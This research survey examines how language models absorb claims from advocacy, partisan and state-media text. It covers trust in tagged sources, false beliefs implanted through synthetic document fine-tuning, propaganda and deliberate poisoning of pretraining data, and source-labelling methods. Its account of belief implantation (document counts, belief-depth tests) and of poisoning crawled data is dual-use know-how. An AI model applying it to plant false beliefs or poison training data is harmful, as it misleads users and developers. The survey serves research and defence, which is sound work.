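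A model asked for one answer should choose the more reliable source's version, even if that source is wrong a quarter of the time. But someone who sees only the answer can't tell how often the source is wrong. The test was also easy in one respect, because the model only had to recall a description. When Berglund and colleagues tried to get the model to act on the more reliable source's description, their early results were inconclusive.

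### An experiment with random tags

In those experiments, two sources disagreed about the same thing. A model might also learn to absorb less from an unreliable source when no other source contradicts it. Researchers use the term implicit meta-learning when a model learns, during ordinary training, to absorb more from some kinds of document than from others. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024) is the classic demonstration.

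The researchers used Pythia, an open-weight model with 2.8 billion parameters, and facts about 4,000 famous people. They replaced each person's name with a meaningless alias, so Cleopatra might become "xyz". Each definition consisted of a tag, an alias and a name. The tags were random six-character strings, so the strings themselves did not indicate that one meant "reliable" and the other "unreliable".

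The first stage of training used definitions of aliases, along with questions and answers about the same aliases. Definitions with the reliable tag always matched the answers, and those with the unreliable tag never did. For example, if a definition with the reliable tag identified "xyz" as Cleopatra, the answers described xyz as a queen. A definition with the unreliable tag might identify "abc" as Socrates, while the answers placed abc in the United Kingdom. The model could therefore predict the answers better by using the definitions with the reliable tag and ignoring the others.

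In the second stage, the model trained on definitions of new aliases, some with each tag, without any questions. All the definitions were correct, so any difference in how well the model learned them had to come from the tags. The researchers then asked the model about the new aliases.

The model answered better when the definition had carried the reliable tag. The gap was small but statistically significant over 20 repetitions, and it was larger when the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias. The model had learned to predict the text of both kinds of definition equally well, so the difference lay in how much it used their content.

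The effect first became noticeable in models with about 1 billion parameters and grew with size, partly because larger models know more about the famous people. The gap shrank when the tags were less reliable and disappeared when they were right only half the time. When the tags were accurate 95 percent of the time, the model relied more on a false definition with the good tag than on a true one with the bad tag, even though the training data included answers that contradicted the false one. A model could likewise rely on a false allegation because a trusted newspaper carelessly repeated it.

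Krasheninnikov and colleagues also found a result that doesn't fit. When they gave some of the second-stage definitions a tag the model had never seen, it did better on direct questions about names with that tag than with the reliable one, even though a new source should earn less trust than one with a perfect record. They can't explain this result, which disappeared when they combined the two stages, a setup closer to how developers train models in practice. On these direct questions, the effect also appeared only when the person's name came last in the definition.

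*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes this kind of learning as inference, in which the model infers that a source is reliable because other training documents confirm what it said. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest a more mechanical explanation. After the first stage, the weight changes that helped the model predict a definition with the reliable tag also tended to help with questions about that alias, more than the changes for definitions with the unreliable tag did.

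The researchers also checked whether the model stores a record of the tags. They trained a simple classifier on the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, to identify which tag had come with an alias. In the standard word order, the classifier did no better than guessing. So the model probably doesn't look up where it learned something and then decide how far to trust it. If that holds for larger models, a model that discounted Harlow's complaint in training may be unable to tell a user that it did so, or why.

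*Fresh in memory* (2025) found that a model's activations reveal how recently it trained on something, and that the model can use this information. The order of training documents could therefore also affect how a model resolves contradictions between them, which would matter when a judgment arrives years after a complaint. The experiment doesn't show that models favor later documents.

### How deep a trained belief can go

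Slocum and colleagues implant false claims using a method they call synthetic document fine-tuning. They used it on 24 claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. For each claim, the process began with a detailed description of a world in which the claim was true. A language model then wrote news articles, textbook passages and other documents set in that world. For example, one set of documents assumed that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

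The researchers measured what they call belief depth with three kinds of test:

- **Generality.** Does the model use the claim in related work? They asked it to write code for a smart oven, or to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, without mentioning the claim.
- **Robustness.** Does the model keep to the claim under pressure? They told it that its training had included something false, asked it to find errors in a text that assumed the claim, and had another model argue against the claim for four turns.
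- **Internal representation.** Does the claim look true inside the model? They trained classifiers to separate true statements from false ones by the model's activations, then applied them to the implanted claim.

Most of the implanted claims did well on all three, except those that contradicted basic knowledge, such as a false law of gravity. Giving a smaller reasoning model more time to think hardly weakened its implanted beliefs. A stricter classifier could still pick out most of the false claims, but not the most plausible ones, such as invented recent events. Claims in a lawsuit are usually of this kind, because a lawyer picks a story that a judge could believe and the events are often missing from the model's training data.

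Belief in a claim typically emerged after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens, and grew stronger with more. For plausible claims, training repeatedly on a smaller set worked about as well. Højmark and Scheurer (2026), in *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, report good results at Apollo Research with about 9,600 longer documents. They also found that models could often recall a claim when asked but failed to use it in their work.

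These numbers don't give a threshold for ordinary pretraining. In the fine-tuning experiments, documents about a single claim made up half or more of the training data, while 10,000 stories about Denby would be a tiny fraction of pretraining data. A claim might need more documents in pretraining, or fewer if they were varied. Slocum and colleagues found that varied documents did little to improve the model's answers to direct questions but greatly improved its use of a claim in related reasoning. A famous lawsuit naturally produces this variety through news reports, expert commentary, blog posts and advice to customers.

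The researchers then tested whether it matters who makes the claim. They rewrote their finished documents to include well-known, credible people and institutions, believable invented ones, or none at all. These changes made no noticeable difference to belief. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so it is unclear which change caused the drop.

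Starting from a set of poor documents, Slocum and colleagues substantially strengthened a model's belief in a claim by removing contradictions and stating the claim more directly. Making the documents more realistic did little. A legal team makes the same two improvements when it keeps every filing and interview on message.

### Why sources mattered in some experiments and not others

The experiments gave the models different tasks, so one team's finding that models learn whom to trust doesn't contradict another's finding that they ignore credibility.

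| Experiment | Did sources disagree in the test? | How could the model learn whom to trust? | Effect of the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berglund and colleagues | Yes | Matching descriptions of other chatbots | Large |
| Li and colleagues | Yes | Biographies that backed one group | Grew with the backing |
| Krasheninnikov and colleagues | No | Answers that fit or contradicted earlier definitions | Small |
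| Slocum and colleagues | No | Reputations learned before the experiment | Little or none |

The most important difference is probably that the training data in the first three experiments repeatedly showed which sources were right, so a model that noticed could predict other documents better. In Slocum and colleagues' experiment, a famous university's name did not help predict whether a document supported the claim, because every document did. The model may have known that the university was respected without having any reason to learn more from documents that named it. Training also did not reward the model for heeding notices that a document was false, which could explain why those notices had so little effect.

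Conflict may also matter, because a source's reputation is most useful for choosing between two answers, and the synthetic documents offered only one. Many of their claims contradicted what the model had learned earlier, but the new training data didn't include the contradicting documents. The number of documents may matter too. Krasheninnikov and colleagues gave the model one definition of each new alias, so a small difference could still show. After thousands of documents that agree, belief may be so strong that a source's credibility can't add much.

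Researchers have not directly tested any of these explanations, and the experiments used different models and measures. If a source's track record is what matters, a model would have difficulty learning it for legal complaints. It could learn how often complaints prove right only from documents that connect allegations to outcomes, but many cases settle without a finding, and reporters usually cover the filing of a dramatic lawsuit more widely than its dismissal. Stories that repeat an allegation as fact would also make the complaint look confirmed. Researchers have tested little of this on real advocacy, though some have trained models on partisan text, and others have tried labeling documents by putting their web addresses at the start.

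### Beliefs from a prompt and beliefs from training

In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) compared false claims that a model reads in its prompt with false claims that it learns in training. They mainly used Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. To train in the claims, they fine-tuned 25 copies of the model, each on 10,000 documents about one false claim. For the comparison, they put the claim in a marked section of the prompt and left the model unchanged.

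They counted a model as believing a claim if it acted on the claim without mentioning the prompt as its source. The unchanged model almost never did this, because when it went along with a claim, it nearly always added a phrase like "the provided facts state that". The separately trained copies used their claims as their own knowledge and were much harder to persuade to abandon them. Slocum and colleagues had found a similar difference in a larger model, which used claims from a prompt in many tasks but often abandoned them when challenged.

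Sutradhar and Roger wanted to make the prompt work as well as training, because training a new copy for every claim is slow. They fine-tuned a single model on documents about many false claims, putting each claim in the marked section before its document, and then tested it on new claims. On simple questions, belief rose from 9 percent in the unchanged model to 65 percent after training on 100 claims and 86 percent after 10,000. When a user objected twice, this model held to its claims better than the unchanged model did, but not as well as the copies trained on a single claim.

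They also looked for signs of doubt in the model's activations by translating them into words. In the unchanged model, words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared more often than usual when the prompt contained a false claim. This increase did not appear in the model trained to accept prompted claims. All the models in the study were small, and a more capable one might notice the falsehood more often. The test claims came from the same generator as most of the training claims, and belief was lower for claims from other collections.

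Sutradhar and Roger want to study how models behave when they believe something false, so they count it as a failure when a model mentions the prompt. But a good answer to someone reading about Harlow's lawsuit should include "according to the complaint you gave me." An ordinary model tends to keep that attribution when it reads a claim in context and to lose it when it learns the claim from documents that state it as fact.

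The habit of attribution also seems easy to damage, since training on documents about only 100 claims removed much of it. A company that trained a model to turn clients' files into confident reports might weaken the habit by accident, though nobody appears to have tested this. Attribution to the prompt survived best for events after the model's original training data ended, because the model had no other knowledge of them. A newly filed lawsuit is one such event, so a model that reads the complaint in a prompt is more likely to attribute its claims to the plaintiff than a model trained on coverage of the case a year later.

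## What partisan and state-controlled text does to models

Most experiments on contradictory documents use falsehoods that researchers planted, such as invented biographies or math errors. Real advocacy comes in many genres, usually unlabeled, and other websites copy it, so it is hard even to measure how much of it a training set contains.

### How much advocacy training sets contain

Text from courts and parliaments is easiest to count when a dataset stores it separately. The Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection from 2020, has about 51 gigabytes of American court opinions and about 5 gigabytes of European Parliament proceedings. Judges wrote these opinions, but the opinions repeat many allegations. Pile of Law, a legal collection of about 256 gigabytes, also includes court filings. OpenDebateEvidence has more than 3.5 million documents from American competitive debate. Most US federal briefs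 are kept in the courts' paid records system, so a general web crawl probably holds far more news about lawsuits than briefs.

Press releases are harder to count because they are scattered across company websites, newswires and the news pages that copy them. Researchers have measured state media better, because they can look up which outlets governments own or control. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, extracted 118 million state media pages from FineWeb, a family of public training sets built from the web archive Common Crawl. Removing pages repeated across crawls would leave 58 million.

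These pages come from both independent public broadcasters, such as the BBC, and controlled outlets, such as Russia's RT. Together they make up only 0.2 to 0.6 percent of the English pages in each crawl. The share is much higher in some languages with little other text online, at 17.8 percent for Uyghur and 7.8 percent for Belarusian. Controlled outlets supply nearly 60 percent of the state media pages in both languages.

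The share of English state media pages that came from controlled outlets rose from 39 percent in 2013 to 93 percent in 2025. These figures apply the 2025 labels to every year. With the 2022 labels, the share rises from 33 to 82 percent. Li, Haider and colleagues attribute the latest jump to publishers blocking web crawlers, because the number of pages from independent outlets fell several-fold while the number from controlled ones changed much less. Something similar could happen with company news. Denby wants its press releases copied as widely as possible, whereas a newspaper that investigates Denby may block crawlers to protect its subscriptions.

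Some propagandists may be writing for models on purpose. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports that Common Crawl contains pages from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that has published millions of pieces of propaganda. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) shows that attackers could also plant text through public discussion pages on other people's websites. Developers filter crawls before training on them, so a page in Common Crawl may not reach a model. Graf and colleagues built a method for estimating how much planted text survives this filtering.

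### From Chinese state media to a chatbot's answers

The most thorough work on how partisan and state-controlled text affects models is a set of six studies published in *Nature*. Hendrix (2026) covered the studies for Tech Policy Press in May 2026, in *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda*, and told readers to "expect your chatbot to parrot propaganda". The studies support a weaker conclusion, because only one of them changed a model's training, and that model was small. The studies of commercial chatbots were observational.

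In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched 189 million Chinese pages from CulturaX, another training set derived from Common Crawl, for text from 530,694 Chinese newspaper articles that they could trace to government scripts and 198,872 articles from an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas. About 3.1 million pages, or 1.64 percent, shared enough five-word sequences with a state article to count as a match, which is 41 times the number of pages from Chinese Wikipedia. Among pages that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions, 3 to 24 percent matched.

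By contrast, Li, Haider and colleagues put state media at 0.2 percent of Chinese pages, but they counted only the outlets' own websites. Just 12 percent of the matching pages in CulturaX came from known government or news sites, and 12 percent of 1.64 percent is also about 0.2 percent. The datasets and definitions differ, so the agreement is partly luck. Still, counting pages on official sites misses most of the copies, just as a count of pages on Denby's website would miss the news stories that reuse its press releases.

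Commercial developers may not have trained on text found in a public dataset, so Waight and colleagues tested commercial models directly. They gave the models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of the state articles. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from other Chinese web pages. The phrases were probably in the training data, but a model can memorize a slogan without producing answers that support it.

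The third study tested causation directly. The researchers continued pretraining Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model that had seen very little Chinese, on one of three sets of Chinese documents: scripted news, unscripted news from state-controlled media on similar topics and dates, or ordinary web text. They then gave every version the same English training in following instructions and asked it questions in Chinese about China's leaders and institutions.

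After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answer was more favorable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80 percent of the time. If training had made no difference, the figure would have been 50 percent. Training on unscripted news or ordinary web text also made answers more favorable, but less so. The comparison with unscripted news matters most because it suggests that scripting had an effect beyond that of training on Chinese news about the same events. Asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes. After 64,000 documents, the version trained on ordinary web text still answered yes, while the version trained on scripted news answered that China is a democratic country.

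The effect in this experiment is probably larger than commercial training would produce. The state articles came last in the model's training, and later text tends to affect a model more than earlier text. The training data also included little other Chinese writing to offset them. The experiment shows that scripted news can shift a model's answers, but not how much it has shifted those of ChatGPT or Claude.

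### The same question in two languages

The effect in the experiment was strongest in Chinese and weaker in most other languages. If state media has influenced commercial models, they should therefore describe China's government more favorably in Chinese than in English. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5 answers without knowing which answer came from a question asked in Chinese. They judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favorable 75.3 percent of the time. For questions that weren't about China, the figure was 52.8 percent, which is consistent with chance, so the model was not just more positive about everything in Chinese.

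With language models as judges, the figure was 69 percent for Claude Sonnet, 88 percent for the larger Claude Opus, 73 percent for GPT-3.5, and 84 percent for GPT-4o. The gap also appeared in a fifth study, which used questions about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party that people had asked ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites. These are all older models, but the researchers replicated the language comparison on the newest ones available when the paper came out.

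A gap between languages could have other causes. People who write in Chinese may view China more favorably for reasons unrelated to state scripts, and developers may post-train models differently in different languages. A developer's choices can also have a large effect. DeepSeek-R1, from a Chinese company under Chinese regulation, gave a more favorable answer than GPT-4o to 99 percent of the prompts.

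In the sixth study, Waight and colleagues looked for the same pattern in 37 other countries, each home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of its official language. They asked four models 4,941 questions about these countries, in English and in the local language. In countries with less press freedom, the local-language answer was more likely to be the more favorable of the two. The pattern held when they compared local languages with Spanish or Chinese instead of English, and it appeared only for questions about the country itself.

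This is a correlation across countries that differ in many ways besides press freedom. It may also come partly from the freest countries, where some models were less favorable in the local language than in English, perhaps because independent newspapers there publish a lot of criticism. The researchers acknowledge that each study has other possible explanations, but argue that state influence on training data best explains all six together. That seems right for China, where they examined every step, but for the other 37 countries they have evidence only for the last step.

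They expect an institution to influence models most when it produces a lot of text, repeats the same phrases, and writes in a language that is spoken mostly in one country and has little other text. A company disputing a lawsuit in English lacks that last advantage. But there may be very little writing about the Denby D4, and a topic with few other sources could be as easy to dominate as a language with little text.

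### Influence through search

A chatbot can also draw on state media when it searches the web to answer a question. A developer could prevent this by removing state outlets from the search results, without retraining the model.

Li, Haider and colleagues tested this by asking four older models 720 questions about 251 disputed territories, such as whether Crimea belongs to Russia or Ukraine, and giving them state media articles to draw on. When the articles came only from the country whose language the question was in, the models tended to shift toward that country's claims. A country's English-language articles, written for foreigners, had a stronger effect than those in its own language. Using articles from all the countries in a dispute made the answers more consistent across languages.

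State media also lowered accuracy in 8 of 16 settings and raised it in 2, whereas Wikipedia articles raised it in 7 of 8. But the researchers used Wikipedia as the answer key, so its articles were bound to raise accuracy. Pooling the rival countries' articles led to the lowest accuracy, even though it made answers more consistent. If Harlow's and Denby's filings were the only search results, a model might likewise give the same answer every time and still be wrong.

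Carragher (2026), in *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited*, measured which outlets AI systems cite. For questions in English, none of five systems cited state-controlled outlets significantly more than their web traffic would predict, and Copilot cited them less. When people asked in their country's own language, the systems cited that country's state-controlled outlets 1.65 times as often as commercial outlets with the same traffic. This gap arose mostly because commercial outlets got only 61 percent of the citations their traffic predicted, while state-controlled outlets got almost exactly the predicted number. The cause may therefore be paywalls and blocked crawlers more than a preference for state-controlled outlets.

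The evidence is also thin. It comes from 2,961 citations in 16 countries, and Carragher warns that statistical claims from this data are hard to defend. In a separate comparison that counted each country once, state outlets were cited more than their traffic predicted in 7 of 10 countries, which could easily be chance. Russia and China account for most of the difference between questions in local languages and in English. People also wrote their own questions instead of translating a fixed set, so the Russian questions may have been about different things.

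### Left and right in training data

Partisan writing within one country raises similar questions. For *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025), Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues sampled English documents from the training data of three open models, excluding subsets devoted to code and math. They used language models to label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

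| Dataset | Used to train | Left | Right | Left-to-right ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, pretraining | 3.8% | 2.2% | 1.8 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, late pretraining | 3.1% | 1.8% | 1.7 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.1% | 1.4% | 2.3 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.5% | 1.8% | 2.6 |
| SFT mix | OLMo 3, post-training | 2.3% | 0.4% | 6.3 |
| DPO mix | OLMo 3, post-training | 1.9% | 0.4% | 4.5 |

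Politically engaged text makes up an average of 5.4 percent of the pretraining samples. This is a rough upper limit on the share of openly partisan advocacy, since the label also covers blog posts by people merely giving an opinion. The label would miss most advocacy about products and lawsuits, which is neither left-wing nor right-wing.

Ceron and colleagues then compared the data's position on eight policy issues, such as migration and social welfare, with the models' answers to policy questions. They scored the data's position on each issue as

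(supporting documents − opposing documents) / (supporting + opposing documents)

If 80 documents support a larger welfare state and 20 oppose it, the score is 0.6. Data and model scores were closely correlated, at 0.88 on average out of a maximum of 1.

These correlations are weak evidence that the data caused the models' views. Each rests on only eight issues, and the pretraining datasets' positions correlated with each other at 0.96. Falcon's answers would therefore probably match Pythia's training data almost as well as they match Falcon's own. To show causation, researchers need to change the data and retrain the models.

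They also disagree about which stage of training matters more. Ceron and colleagues found that OLMo 3 already leaned the same way after pretraining, though more weakly. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compared three other model families before and after post-training, and concluded that post-training produces or greatly amplifies the partisan pattern. Models with only pretraining often fail to answer survey questions properly, which makes any leaning look weaker. Both findings could be true if pretraining supplies a leaning and post-training teaches the model to express it consistently.

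Post-training can also hide a partisan leaning. In *The Neutral Mask* (2026), researchers pushed a model's internal activations in a partisan direction while it wrote. This made the pretrained model's text partisan, but the post-trained model's text stayed balanced. The paper concludes that post-training leaves the partisan structure in place. Part of its evidence is that a partisan score calculated from the activations moved equally in both models, but the formula guarantees this whatever the models have learned. The change in the text is more informative, and it shows that a model's balanced answers can be a poor guide to what it learned in pretraining.

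### Training on one side's text

Fine-tuning experiments can show cause because researchers choose the text. *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023) further pretrained two early models on six collections of partisan news and social media, and the models' scores on a political questionnaire shifted. In one of the models, RoBERTa, social media shifted scores on social issues by 1.60 points on average, compared with 0.64 for news. News had more effect on economic scores, shifting them by 0.90 points, compared with 0.61 for social media.

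A small amount of text can give a model a political identity. *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024) describes RightWingGPT, a version of GPT-3.5 that moved to the right on all four political tests after fine-tuning on 31,848 short texts totaling 6.8 million tokens. LeftWingGPT used 34,434 texts, including left-leaning answers that GPT-3.5 had written to political questions. Such examples train a model directly on partisan answers, which is easier than having it infer a position from news stories or briefs.

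Fine-tuning can also change a model's political answers when the training text isn't about politics. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026), models fine-tuned to favor coastal or Southern teams often gave different political answers from the original model, but the differences had no clear partisan direction. The models may have learned to state opinions freely, or just become less coherent. Researchers who compare a fine-tuned model only with the original could mistake such changes for the influence of partisan text.

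Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026), in *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, avoided this problem by comparing two sets of text on the same subjects. They took 52,304 political articles that appear in both Wikipedia and Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopedia from Elon Musk's company xAI, and fine-tuned copies of the same model on either the Wikipedia or the Grokipedia versions. They then had simulated users with different politics argue with each copy for five turns and recorded how often the model endorsed a user's argument.

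After training on Wikipedia, Qwen3-8B endorsed left-leaning users' arguments 13.1 percentage points more often than right-leaning users'. With Grokipedia training, the gap was −1.2 points, so it had disappeared or slightly reversed. In the larger Qwen3-32B, the gap fell from 8.6 points to 0.1. The original models had also favored left-leaning users, even when users on both sides defended the same position for different reasons.

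This shift in whose arguments a model accepts is worrying for legal work. It fits Zahraei and colleagues' finding that one-sided training can make a model underrate good arguments for the other side. A model trained mostly on plaintiffs' accounts of product lawsuits might be biased this way even if it had learned nothing false about Denby, so factual questions about batteries wouldn't reveal the problem.

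### Adopting a side's facts or its opinions

Most of these experiments measure opinions or tone, such as whether a model praises a government, supports a policy or endorses a user's argument. These outcomes don't show that the model has accepted a false statement of fact. A model could write warmly about Denby and still have information about all 31 reports of overheating, and it could treat the claim about cell spacing as true even if it wrote coolly about Harlow.

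Tian and Rizoiu's test with posts about Australian bushfires was small, but it is more direct evidence about facts because models trained on misleading posts repeated the false story of arson arrests. Waight and colleagues also ran a brief study of vaccine schedules in more than 59 countries, which suggests that health authorities can influence models too, especially in languages confined to one country. But a health ministry decides its country's schedule, so a model that repeats it is correct. The study therefore doesn't show how a model would treat a party's disputed account of a fire.

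None of these studies isolates legal briefs or opposition research, and state media is an imperfect substitute for either. A government that controls the press can remove its critics' replies as well as publish its own story. In a lawsuit, Denby's answer contradicts Harlow's complaint, and both may end up in the training data. Briefs also identify who wrote them and for whom, while most of the pages that matched Chinese state articles were not on known government or news sites.

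Opposition research would be especially hard to study with the usual tests, because everything in a good file may be true. A model trained on the file about the state senator might answer every question about the March vote correctly, and so pass a test of factual recall, but still infer that the senator opposes battery regulation because the file omits the May vote. A test of tone might show that the model had become less favorable to the senator, but not whether the evidence justified the change.

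## Training methods that keep claims tied to their sources

Web crawlers record the address of every page they copy, but most developers discard it before training and give the model only the text. As *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of media literacy in language models, points out, models then have to tell sources apart mainly by superficial features of style, and a state propaganda office can write in good newspaper style. Researchers have tried or proposed several ways to keep a claim attached to its source during training, the simplest of which is to include each page's address with its text.

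### Web addresses and other labels

In metadata conditioning, developers train a model on documents preceded by information about them. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, used the name of the website, so every Wikipedia article began with Wikipedia's domain name. Training then pushed down

−log p(next token | website, text so far)

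for the words of the document only. The model could use the website to predict the text, but got no reward for predicting the website. If Harlow's complaint came from a site that publishes plaintiffs' filings, the model would have a way to predict "this defect caused the fire" without learning anything about the D4.

Gao and colleagues trained this way for the first 90 percent of pretraining and left out the labels for the last 10 percent, so that the model would also work on ordinary prompts. The last stage matters because a model trained with labels throughout got 29 percent of a set of hard science questions right when tested without labels, compared with 43 percent after ordinary training.

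A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained with both stages averaged 56.7 percent on ten benchmarks after 160 billion tokens. Ordinary training reached 55.7 percent on the same amount of text and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7 percent, so the labels reduced the data needed by a third. Models of all four sizes, up to 8 billion parameters, improved. Gao and colleagues concluded from tests with scrambled addresses that the label mainly serves to group documents from the same source.

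In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi compared several labels on a model of similar size: full web addresses, ratings of educational quality, and labels for topic and format. They left 10 percent of the documents unlabeled throughout. With web addresses, the model needed 60 billion tokens to match ordinary training on 100 billion. The other labels gave no clear benefit, and adding a quality rating to the address removed the gain. They could not reproduce the improvement from Gao and colleagues' two-stage recipe, perhaps because they used different data and tests.

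Adding addresses raised the average from 46.7 to 47.8 percent when the prompt included five worked examples, but only from 46.7 to 46.9 percent when it included none. A shopper who types "Are Denby batteries safe?" gives the model no examples, so people who ask short questions might not get even the modest gain seen with five examples.

### Why coarse labels didn't help

The quality ratings had only three values, because the dataset had already dropped every page that scored below 3 out of 5. There were 24 topic labels and 24 format labels, which makes 576 combinations. A model can probably infer most of this information from a document's opening sentences, while a page's address is much more specific.

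In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation by making the other labels more detailed. They kept an extra digit of the quality rating and had a language model describe each document's topic and format in its own words instead of choosing from a list. The table gives average scores on nine benchmarks after training on 100 billion tokens.

| Label before the text | Average score |
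|---|---|
| None | 46.7% |
| Web address | 47.7% |
| Quality, three levels | 46.6% |
| Quality, finer scale | 47.3% |
| Topic and format, 576 combinations | 46.7% |
| Topic and format, free description | 47.3% |

The finer quality ratings saved as much data as addresses did, and the free descriptions saved about half as much, so the earlier conclusion that addresses were the only information that helped was too strong. Giving the model both an address and a fine quality rating sped up early training but had no added benefit by the end.

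For legal documents, this suggests a label that gives the case, the party and the type of filing. "Legal filing" would be a poor label, and a domain name might be no better, since Harlow's complaint, Denby's answer and the judge's ruling could all come from the same court website. Even the more detailed label would apply to a whole document, so the admission and the denial in Denby's answer would share it.

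Fan and colleagues also tried putting the label after the text and training the model to predict it. This reduced the training data needed by about a fifth when the labels were free-form descriptions of topic and format, or coarse quality ratings. Something similar might suit advocacy better than a label at the start. To predict "press release from the manufacturer" at the end of a page, a model would have to learn to recognize one, and it could use that skill on a document pasted into a prompt without its source.

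### Learning faster is not the same as discounting

These studies measured how much text a model needs and how well it does on benchmarks, most of which test school science, general knowledge and everyday reasoning. None of them presents two parties' accounts of an event and tests which one the model treats as true. A model could score a point higher on every benchmark and still repeat Harlow's allegation as fact.

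One of the ten benchmarks that Gao and colleagues used asks about common misconceptions, which makes it more relevant here than the others. Labels raised the score from 35.2 to 38.5 percent, but ordinary training on 50 percent more data raised it to 37.8, so most of the gain may reflect faster learning. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi mention that Allen-Zhu and Li found, in earlier experiments on artificial data, that marking credible documents with a special token could help. This method is more relevant to advocacy texts, but real documents rarely come with a reliable mark of credibility.

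*MAPLE* (2026) tested labels on questions whose correct answer depends on where the person asking lives. Training on news with its geographic labels gave a modest but consistent benefit beyond that of supplying the same information with the question. The paper suggests similar tests for publication dates and types of source. Each answer in these cases is right in some setting, but the two accounts of Harlow's fire can't both be right. A model could learn to give Harlow's account after a plaintiff's label and Denby's after a company's label without learning anything about which to believe.

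Labels also give advocates something to imitate. When Gao and colleagues put the address of a trivia site before everyday reasoning questions, their model got 61 percent right, compared with 54 percent after the address of an online forum known for offensive posts. Addresses they made up for each benchmark also raised the model's scores slightly. A model trained this way evidently responds to what an address sounds like, so Denby might gain by publishing its releases on a site named after a safety institute. Scrambling the names during training would prevent this, but the model would have to learn about each site from that site's documents alone.

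Even an explicit statement that a source is worthless may not be enough. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) gave two models multiple-choice questions with four options and told them which one a predictor had picked. The prompt also stated the predictor's accuracy r, and said that its errors fell evenly on the three wrong options. The pick should therefore multiply the odds of that option, compared with any other, by

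r / ((1 − r) / 3)

At an accuracy of 25 percent this equals 1, so the predictor's pick should change nothing. At 0 percent it equals 0, so the models should have ruled that pick out. But both models moved substantially toward the pick in both cases. They read the accuracy in a prompt. Training on labels might work better, but only if the training data shows what the label implies.

Sutradhar and Roger found that a model can learn to believe the claims under a label if the documents that follow always agree with them. If a developer labels complaints correctly but also trains on hundreds of news stories that state the same allegations as fact, the model might learn that complaints are usually right.

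Developers can also use labels to trace an answer back to its training data. *DebugLM* (2026) trains a model to associate each dataset with a tag and to give that tag with its answer when the prompt contains a special token. A developer might discover that a reassuring answer about the D4 came from a collection of press releases, and then remove or filter the collection. The tags cover whole datasets because tracking each document would take too much computation, so they couldn't separate Denby's releases from anyone else's in the same collection.

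### Recording who said what

A more ambitious proposal would change the claims themselves. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes Scientist AI, a design that the nonprofit LawZero is developing in Montreal. Its central part, the Predictor, would take a statement and return the probability that it is true. Bengio and colleagues mainly want to build an AI system with no goals of its own, but their plan for preparing its training data is directly relevant to advocacy texts.

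LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* proposes training data in which every item is either a factual observation or a communication act. Factual observations are direct measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proven statements. Everything else, including any contested claim, is a communication act, which records who said what but not whether it is true. In the paper's example, the data would record that the Flat Earth Society said in 2025 that the Earth constantly accelerates upward. The Predictor should give the claim itself a negligible probability because it conflicts with so much else.

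The allegation in Harlow's complaint might become this record, with an invented date:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Speaker | Dana Harlow, through a lawyer |
| Date | March 3, 2026 |
| Venue | Complaint in Harlow v. Denby Batteries |
| Claim | The spacing of the D4's cells caused the garage fire |

The record is true even if a faulty socket caused the fire. Whether the claim is true is a hidden variable that never appears directly in the data, so the Predictor has to infer it. For each recorded claim, a second component, the Explainer, must list the claim's truth among the possible reasons the speaker made it. The Predictor then assigns a probability that the claim is true, and training adjusts that probability according to how well it fits the rest of the data.

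Suppose the Predictor starts at 50 percent. It has learned that a lawyer would file a complaint like Harlow's 90 percent of the time if the claim were true and 60 percent of the time if it were false. Companies in Denby's position deny true claims 90 percent of the time and false ones always. The odds are then

(0.9 / 0.6) × (0.9 / 1.0) = 1.35, and 1.35 / 2.35 = 57%

Forty newspapers then repeat the complaint. If they would have done so whether or not the claim was true, the stories multiply the odds by 1, and the probability stays at 57 percent. After a trial, the court finds for Harlow on the cause. If courts make this finding for 80 percent of true claims and 20 percent of false ones, it multiplies the odds by 4:

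1.35 × 4 = 5.4, and 5.4 / 6.4 = 84%

The court's finding would also be a communication act, because it isn't a measurement, a computation or a proof. It deserves more weight than the complaint only because courts are right more often than plaintiffs' lawyers, and the Predictor would have to learn that. The sources and dates in the records should help, since they show that the forty stories came after the complaint and cited it.

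### Objections to the records

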